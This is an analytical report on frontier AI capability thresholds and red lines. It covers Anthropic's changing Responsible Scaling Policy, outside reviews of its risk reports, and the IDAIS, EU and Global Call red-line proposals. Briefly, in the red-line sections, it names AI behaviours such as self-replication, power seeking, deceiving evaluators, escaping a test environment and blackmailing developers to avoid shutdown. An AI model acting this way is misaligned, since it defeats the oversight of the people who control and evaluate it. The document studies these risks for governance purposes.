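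A company also has to revise a derived threshold regularly, because the threshold depends on facts outside the model. If serious attempts rose from one every five years to two a year, a model's ability to explain published methods would add one in 5,000 to the yearly risk, and the company would have to lower its threshold to that ability even though no model had changed.

The method has limited support in the industry. Experts in the survey agreed more strongly with basing capability thresholds on threat models (1.05), which describe how harm might happen, than on risk thresholds (0.54). Respondents from private companies were neutral on using risk thresholds (−0.08), while others favoured it (0.70). Sectors were unevenly represented in the survey, so the gap may not be typical of the industry. But the companies' doubts are understandable, because every figure in the middle columns of the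 table above is a guess, and nobody has yet produced good estimates for biological attacks.

### Undefined words and missing baselines

Words such as "meaningful" and "significant" are the best-known weakness of company thresholds. Jackson and colleagues argue that their meaning can shift as models improve, so that a company never reaches the point of acting. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, partly agrees. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports a consensus on the core biological threshold, which is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use biological threats, compared with other resources. But the Forum acknowledges that companies must use their own judgement about what counts as "significant", which makes their standards hard to compare.

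The comparison with "other resources" matters just as much, and companies used different baselines for it. In the wording that the Forum collected in May 2025, OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with online resources from 2023, and Amazon with the research and tools publicly available at the time of the test.

Suppose novices complete 10% of a set of laboratory tasks with the tools of 2021, 25% with today's public tools, including free AI models, and 30% with a new model. The new model triples their success rate compared with 2021, but raises it by a fifth compared with today's tools. Two companies using different baselines could therefore disagree about whether the same results show significant or trivial help.

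Jackson and colleagues object to baselines that include earlier AI models because such baselines make growing danger look like normal progress. This criticism applies less to Google DeepMind's current framework, which uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. OpenAI states no baseline for its two cyber levels, and they arguably do not need one, since they describe what the model does rather than how much it adds.

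Another weakness is unclear scope. Jackson and colleagues ask whether a threshold that refers to automating an attack means with a novice or an expert directing the model. A company that tests only with novices may underestimate what an expert could achieve. Microsoft's biological thresholds address this by grading both the user and the weapon. In the 2025 wording, meaningful help counted as high if it went to an expert with a new threat or to someone with a general scientific education and a known threat. Significantly lowering the barriers for a low-skilled person with a known threat counted as critical. But companies define skill levels differently, so a science graduate could be medium-skilled to Microsoft and a "novice" to OpenAI.

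Adding more levels partly addresses Jackson and colleagues' complaint about yes-or-no cut-offs. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" below some of its critical ones, for models that could cause significant but not severe harm. It also sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. These reduce the jump from no response to a full response, but more levels require more definitions. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of staff at the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that the company does not explain how "significant" differs from "severe". This is the main difference between the company's two biological levels.

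### What can be said for qualitative wording

Qualitative wording has some advantages. Tests go out of date quickly, and so would a threshold written as a score on one. "Expert-level help for a novice" still means something after models have mastered every current test. A fixed score also gives developers a target to train towards or stay just below. Experts in the survey agreed that thresholds are vulnerable to this problem, known as Goodhart's law (1.20). They gave only moderate support to numerical thresholds (0.62), and about a third neither agreed nor disagreed.

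A threshold described in words also lets experts weigh evidence that no single score captures. The Forum recommends combining several kinds of test, such as tests of whether a model can help obtain materials, troubleshoot laboratory procedures or carry out research by itself. A model that does moderately well on all of these might be more dangerous than one that excels at one and fails the rest.

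A company can also make vague wording stricter by deciding in advance to err on the side of caution when it is unsure. OpenAI strengthened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out Critical capability. Google DeepMind builds the same standard into its tracked level for models that might evade oversight, which applies when the company "cannot rule out" that a model would significantly undermine human control. Someone still has to decide how much testing is enough to rule a capability out.

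The best defence of qualitative wording is that many safety laws depend on it. British nuclear operators must do what is "reasonably practicable", which is no more precise than "meaningful uplift". But inspectors and courts interpret that phrase, whereas AI companies mostly interpret their own thresholds. Until someone else interprets them, a company could at least publish, before it tests a model, which results it would count as "significant" and what baseline it will use. It could still change tests that become too easy, but it would have to do so before it knew its next model's scores.

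## What happened when models came close to capability thresholds?

When models came close to a capability threshold, their developers usually could not tell whether the models had crossed it. The developers mostly added the safeguards anyway. They also rewrote several thresholds as models approached them, and Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause.

Anthropic has the longest record. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. By July 2026 it had issued nine versions.

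### The promise to pause

Anthropic's policy began as a set of if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of capability, the company would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to specify them once it knew more about such models.

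If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to wait. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". A model's capabilities determined when Anthropic had to act, but whether it could go ahead depended on the level of risk, and Anthropic didn't put a number on what level was acceptable.

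The promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces how it grew. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, it was enough that another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to press the US government for regulation. This change was made in a footnote, but it widened the exception considerably, because a careless rival is much more common than an imminent catastrophe.

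The October 2024 version also relaxed the testing rules. Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. It also doubled the interval between full assessments from three months to six and dropped a sixfold buffer meant to give early warning.

Some of these changes followed lapses. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it finished one round of tests three days late, ran some tests without basic techniques for eliciting a model's abilities, and did not design its tests in one area to provide the buffer. It judged the resulting risk minimal. It dropped the buffer on the grounds that nobody could predict capability gains well enough to size one. That was probably true, but a buffer is needed because of that kind of uncertainty.

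### Stronger protection without proof

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, though it had not confirmed this. The safeguards included classifiers, which are AI filters that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content.

In its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) called this situation a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low. But the tests mostly measured knowledge, so passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

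Acting on suspicion was the right decision because a missing filter could contribute to an attack, which is worse than blocking some harmless questions. But such caution depends on the safeguards being affordable. Anthropic found the cost of ASL-3 reasonable and warned that the cost of higher levels might not be.

The uncertainty also made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act too. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade them, but "we cannot rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument.

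The activated safeguards did not cover everyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in the classifiers that lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. For those 11 months, Anthropic treated its models as protected although an important part of the protection was missing for one group of users.

### Version 3.0 withdraws the promise

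On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with two lists. One contains measures the company plans to take whatever its competitors do, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic would like to follow but "cannot commit to following" alone. These include security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model's weights.

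Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also considered some of the higher safeguards impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND had described its top level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

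Anthropic could have complied with its old policy by defining ASL-4 loosely enough to be easy to achieve, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also changed the policy because it gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could mean a pause.

The new policy instead relies on disclosure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and some internal ones, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also publish a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals and report on its progress. No finding in a Risk Report automatically blocks a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to release a model.

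In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. In his view, the old safety levels were valuable because they forced the company either to do what it had promised, even if that proved expensive, or to admit that it hadn't. Under the new policy, the company must make a "strong argument" that a model is safe, but it also decides what counts as strong. Mowshowitz considers the new policy a plan of action with no real commitments about releases.

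Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, expected this reaction. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned in the text that it might do so if others did not make similar commitments. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself.

Williams and Freund were also negative at first, mainly because dropping the promise makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive as they studied the details. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better to drop the promise openly than to keep it and use the exception. Using the exception would have given the company a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't.

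They still identify a real loss, because a pause by a leading company would have been a costly and therefore credible warning that might have prompted governments to act. A report that describes an unacceptable risk and then justifies the release will not have the same effect. They also worry that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will weaken their promises without adding transparency.

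The facts are mostly undisputed. Anthropic did have an exception, and the company let people believe its promise was firmer than it was. Mowshowitz is more convincing about the future, because outsiders can learn little more from a commitment that a company can revise when it becomes hard to keep than what the company currently intends. But the new reports do give critics more information to use, as the argument over Anthropic's August 2026 report would show.

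### The two biology thresholds in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred, so that a well-funded team would not have to recruit one.

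In February, version 3.0 set the higher threshold at a model that could "significantly help" such teams make a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. In May, Anthropic lowered the required damage to something comparable to COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to reach, but required the model to substitute for a top specialist, which probably makes it harder. Anthropic said the new wording matched the threat better. Because the threshold changed, a statement from March that a model was below it does not mean the same as one from November.

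Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

Neither judgement mattered as much as it would have under the old policy. Anthropic already had the protections the lower threshold requires. At the higher threshold, it promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. Security against theft by governments remains a recommendation. Before February 2026, Anthropic would have had to put stricter safeguards in place before going ahead, although it had never clearly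 defined them.

### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated AI research more often than any of its other thresholds. Such automation could speed up AI development so much that every other risk arrives before anyone is ready.

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: a model that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and one that can dramatically speed up progress |
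| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As before, but clarified to mean that AI progress itself doubles, rather than researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost; or a doubled pace of progress, plausibly caused by AI and likely to increase further |

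On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the entry-level researcher threshold. It added that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed that threshold and kept only the more demanding one.

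Anthropic did do some of the work, although the timing looks bad. It had already promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage for its most capable models, and it published one for Opus 4.6. It also published its first Risk Report, in which it argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

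Mowshowitz wanted another threshold between what Opus 4.6 could do and the start of runaway progress. Version 3.4 acknowledges that an earlier or more easily measured threshold might be sensible but does not include one.

Under the current definition, progress has doubled only if one year brings roughly the combined gain of two normal years. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of nine times, so doubled progress would mean a gain of about 81 times (9 × 9) in one year. The baseline must be the fastest extended progress that Anthropic had seen before AI contributed much, measured over at least three generations of models.

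In July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI was doing much of the work but overall progress was not speeding up. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress and AI assistance doubled it again, the pace would be unchanged and the threshold would not be met. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace is not a sign of runaway improvement. That makes sense for detecting an explosion in capabilities, but a company could hand most of its research to AI without crossing the threshold. A separate threshold, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, covers part of that danger.

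### The August 2026 Risk Report

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which covers the period to 15 July. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and systems. Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

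Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that that version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two.

METR read the confidential version and calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

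No available measurement could distinguish 1.97 from 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a related METR estimate that recent progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. That range is consistent with the threshold having been crossed or not. The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to the threshold.

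Outsiders could not check the evidence, so they had to rely on METR's judgment of what it shows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. This concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research might help rivals speed up theirs.

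The terms of outside review also varied. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's separate review of the section on misalignment but made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and elect most of the board, gained the power to demand external reviews. It had not used that power for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

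### "May imminently meet"

Anthropic next addressed its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI on 2 November 2026, when it told investors in its stock-market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes the filing and concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

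Eight days later, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions. The company based its decision on its general pace of progress and its expectations for later models, not on results from the models it already had. The day before, its system card for Mythos 5.2 had said that this model did not meet the threshold, although the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count expected as well as observed progress.

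There is good reason to let a company rely on expectations, because benchmark scores show how fast research was going when it developed the models, which may be months earlier. A company that waited for the scores could cross the threshold long before it knew. Zinner points out that Anthropic warned in its first filing, in October, that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards, and admitted in the November version that this had already happened. But outsiders cannot check a company's expectations, and Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

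Anthropic's prospectus also has to attract buyers, which gives the company a strong incentive to sound impressive. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion in total. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, notes that sceptics may see talk of self-improving AI as promotion. But a company can be liable for misleading investors, and METR's separate assessment pointed in the same direction, so promotion is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

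The policy did not require Anthropic to stop anything when it met the threshold. It calls for ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and risk reports with external review. Anthropic also has to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed a version of this goal for biological weapons on 6 October, before it announced that it had met the threshold.

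It is less clear whether the policy's strongest duties now apply. Several depend on Anthropic having a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses the automated research threshold. Anthropic has declared the threshold met without saying that any current model crosses it. It told investors it was still evaluating the implications, and the filing of 2 November mentioned a possible revision of the policy to keep humans in control of developing its most advanced models. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current.

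### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind responded

OpenAI faced the same uncertainty about biology in July 2025, two months after Anthropic. It treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a web browser and other software, as having High capability in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm, but added the safeguards as a precaution.

Astra was a harder case. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capability, and its framework did not fully specify a response to that level. OpenAI had to work out much of the response after it already had the model, which setting thresholds in advance is supposed to prevent.

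Google DeepMind has made more use of early warnings. In August 2025, it judged that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company released the model with additional safeguards, though it had not concluded that the model had reached the critical level. In April 2026, it extended this approach by adding lower "tracked" levels.

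An alert threshold suits the evidence companies usually have, because it lets them respond when a model is close to the critical level without settling whether the model has reached it. But a company can keep adding safeguards at each alert and never decide that question, in which case any duties that depend on reaching the critical level never apply.

### When competitors do not follow

Anthropic's current policy sets out what it will do in several situations involving competitors.

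| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and it is clear that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary |
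| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards | Nothing specific |

Anthropic's own table does not include the last row. Mowshowitz considers the situation in that row the most likely, and expects Anthropic would go ahead. But the company reserves the right to pause in any circumstances, and says it would "strongly consider" pausing if that would make its models safer. The first row may rarely apply, because a company would need clear evidence about its rivals' secret, unreleased models.

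Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong protections and could lower them if its competitors were careless. Now it begins with weaker protections and strengthens them if its competitors are careful or it has a clear lead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also take rivals' models into account.

All these rules rely on marginal risk. Alaga and Chen (2025) argue that this reasoning can normalise rising danger. Suppose four companies offer models that would help an attacker equally well. The yearly chance of a particular attack is 4% if any of the models is available and 1% if none is. A company that withdrew its model would not reduce this chance, because the attacker could use one of the other three. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, although together they have raised the yearly chance of an attack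 by three percentage points.

Suppose one company then releases a better model that raises the chance to 6%. The other three can match it and again report that they have added nothing. Even the first company may have an excuse if a rival was about to release a similar model, because Anthropic's old exception covered competitors that were about to pass a threshold as well as those that already had. The danger rises with each generation, but no company finds a reason to stop when it calculates only the risk it adds.

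The companies can reply that the same example supports them. If one of the four withdraws its model, the chance of an attack stays at 4%, and that company loses customers and influence without improving safety. When a model has close substitutes, this is a good argument against expecting one company to act alone to prevent misuse, but it does not show that a 4% chance of an attack is acceptable.

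The reply is much weaker for other dangers. If a company's own AI might sabotage its research, a careless rival does not make that sabotage less likely. The rival adds a separate danger, and the first company can still reduce the total by fixing its part. Releasing a model may also push competitors to hurry, which would add more risk than a simple comparison of models would show.

Anthropic has tried to limit abuse of marginal-risk arguments. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk others have already created. If a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. These rules make it harder to hide a rise in total risk, but they don't set a level of risk at which the company would stop.

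Nobody has tested the central claim that a unilateral pause could make the world less safe. Anthropic gave it as the main reason for dropping its promise in February 2026. In July, its policy still said that a situation where a careful developer pauses while careless ones keep advancing quickly "has not yet arisen".

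## What makes a threshold a red line?

A red line is a limit that is unacceptable to cross, whatever the precautions. Developers may proceed with a model above a capability threshold once its safeguards are good enough, but not with a model above a red line. Schuett and colleagues used a narrow version in their survey, defining red lines by capabilities that are unacceptable "regardless of mitigations".

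Schuett and colleagues point out that under this definition, red lines can have only one tier. Capability thresholds come in levels because each level requires stronger safeguards than the one below. If the response to crossing a red line is already to stop, a higher level would not change it. Separate dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons, can still have separate red lines.

The definition also makes it hard to bring a model back below a red line once it has crossed it. Under the survey's proposal, a company should pause until its model no longer exceeds the line. Since better safeguards don't count, the company would have to remove the ability or abandon the model.

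Few limits that people call red lines are this strict. Many allow exceptions, and some restrict what people do with AI rather than what AI can do.

### The five lines proposed in Beijing

The best-known list of red lines comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists. Its founding members include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines, which they published in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They also presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

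| Red line | What the statement rules out | What it limits | Where an exception or a judgement comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | A capability | Humans may approve and assist |
| Power seeking | A system that acts to increase its power and influence unduly | A behaviour | "Unduly" |
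| Assisting weapon development | A system that substantially increases people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violates the biological or chemical weapons conventions | An effect on users, and a use | "Substantially" |
| Cyberattacks | A system able to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | A capability | "Serious" |
| Deception | A system able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines | A capability | "Consistently" |

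Under the replication line, a company may let a model copy or improve itself only if people explicitly approve and help. The line covers building new systems of similar or greater ability as well as making exact copies, so it applies to automated AI research. But the statement does not specify how much human involvement is enough, so an engineer could give explicit approval by reading every proposed change or by clicking "approve" once a week.

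The power-seeking red line is the only one that depends purely on what a system does. A model could have the skills to gain influence without crossing the line, as long as it never used them improperly. The word "unduly" is hard to define, because an AI agent that manages an investment fund gains influence whenever it does its job well.

Whether a model crosses the weapons red line depends partly on who uses it, because the same advice might transform what a novice can do but add nothing to what a specialist knows. The line's second half, on violating the weapons conventions, fits AI awkwardly because the conventions bind states. An AI system could only help a state violate them.

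The cyberattack red line applies only to attacks that a system carries out by itself. A system that made human criminals ten times more productive would not cross it, although it might cause more damage than a system that attacked by itself.

Enforcing the other four red lines depends on the one against deception. Regulators can enforce a limit only if they can tell when a model has reached it, and they couldn't trust any measurement of a model that reliably misled its testers.

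Three of the five lines therefore fit the survey's definition, at least in being about capabilities. It is less clear that they apply regardless of mitigations, because "able to" can describe either the model alone or the whole system, including its safeguards. Suppose a model has the skill to copy itself onto other computers, but its developer runs it on a sealed network. If the line applies to the model, the developer has crossed it. If the line applies to the system, the sealed network arguably keeps the developer from crossing it, and the red line works like a capability threshold with mitigations built in. IDAIS uses the word "system" throughout but does not settle which reading is correct.

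IDAIS's Beijing statement is firmer about proof and puts the burden on developers to show that their systems will not cross the lines, for instance through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A later IDAIS statement, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, specifies that developers must show this to the authorities in their own countries. The Beijing statement also calls for governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, so that they can monitor the most advanced systems. Ordinary thresholds thus support the red lines by helping governments find the models that might cross them.

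### Lines on systems and lines on users

The European Union's AI Act contains legally binding prohibitions that people often call red lines. As adopted in 2024, Article 5 bans eight practices:

- using hidden or deceptive techniques to manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
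- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
- scraping images of faces indiscriminately to build recognition databases
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education
- using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- live biometric identification by police in public places

The EU AI Act's bans restrict what sellers and users may do with AI systems. A person can legally unlock a phone with face-recognition software, but police may break the law by using the same software to scan a crowd. The Act does not ban any level of general capability. The provider of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has extra duties but may still sell it.

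Article 5 has exceptions too. An employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live identification to search for victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in serious cases, normally after a court or independent authority approves. The Act calls the risk from banned practices "unacceptable", but its drafters evidently thought some similar uses were worth the risk.

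A limit on users leaves legitimate uses alone. For example, a regulator can fine a company that scores citizens without banning the statistics involved. But such a limit works only when there is someone to punish and the punishment deters them. It does little to stop a terrorist and nothing to stop a system that has escaped everyone's control. A limit on systems would apply before anyone misused them, but it would also take the ability away from honest users.

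Companies can also set limits for their customers, as Anthropic did in early 2026 over a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for an international agreement, Anthropic insisted on keeping its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to uphold the same limits. The dispute was about what the department might do with the models, which already had the relevant abilities.

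China's best-known scheme, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, is closer to a company safety framework. It has "yellow lines", which give early warning, and "red lines", which mark intolerable risk. Below the yellow line, a model is in a green zone and its developer can deploy it routinely with monitoring. Between the lines, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control access. Above the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

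The yellow line serves much the same purpose as Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, and the red line resembles the boundary of Meta's critical tier. The framework's red lines depend on where a developer deploys a model and who might misuse it, as well as on the model's capability. The scheme has three zones but only one tier of red line, as the survey's definition requires.

Other people use the terms almost interchangeably. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for international red lines. He described an AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off, as "too powerful". *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) presents this remark as about "capability thresholds". But Türk's examples were behaviours, which don't reliably show how capable a model is. A fairly weak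 model might attempt blackmail in a test even if a much more capable one never does.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines presents company capability thresholds as red lines already in use. Its example is OpenAI's promise to halt development of a model with Critical cyber capability, but OpenAI promised to halt only until it had specified adequate safeguards. That is a conditional pause, which doesn't meet the campaign's own definition of red lines as prohibitions that apply "under any circumstances".

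### The Global Call and what governments did

The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley organised the campaign. Its *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) lists more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organisations at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates. More than 300 individuals and 90 organisations have now signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai.

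The signatories want governments to agree on clear, verifiable red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign proposes a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and an international inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The campaign gives ten examples of possible red lines but does not endorse particular ones, leaving that choice to scientists and diplomats. Six concern uses, such as handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, mass surveillance, and deceiving people into thinking that a chatbot is human. The other four concern what the campaign calls behaviours: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and systems that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of them. Several examples contain conditions. The one on self-replication covers only systems that can copy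 or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization".

The organisers report that the same six subjects came up independently at every workshop they held, which they see as a sign of possible convergence. But people can agree on a list of subjects much more easily than on a limit. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), which covers one of the largest of these meetings, groups the participants' ideas into seven areas and notes that the specific red lines did not have full consensus.

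Governments have moved towards cooperating on AI risk in general, but not towards agreeing on red lines. The campaign hoped that the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, would produce a document summarising a set of red lines. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports calls for adaptive governance, technical cooperation and wider access, but mentions no red lines.

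In September, 22 leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. The statement proposes exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". Crossing a threshold could therefore lead to a meeting, which is a much weaker consequence than a ban. Neither the United States nor China had signed, although the statement remained open to other countries.

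The next day, President Trump rejected international control over AI as a "globalist scheme" in a speech to the UN General Assembly, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Most leading AI companies are American, so an agreement without the United States would leave out most of the systems it was meant to restrain.

Two of the campaign's organisers also changed their emphasis. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued with the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself, "until it can be done safely". It proposes a common threshold that independent experts would verify, because companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits. Governments may find this conditional moratorium easier to accept than a permanent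 ban, but they would have to agree on what "safely" means.

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Even if they meet that deadline, the framework will arrive almost a year after the campaign's deadline. Guterres complained that governments too often "are playing catch-up", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

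The clearest agreement between rival powers is older and much narrower. In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Guterres repeated the principle to the Security Council in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The principle limits governments' own conduct, but it is easy for them to accept because few leaders want to give up that decision.

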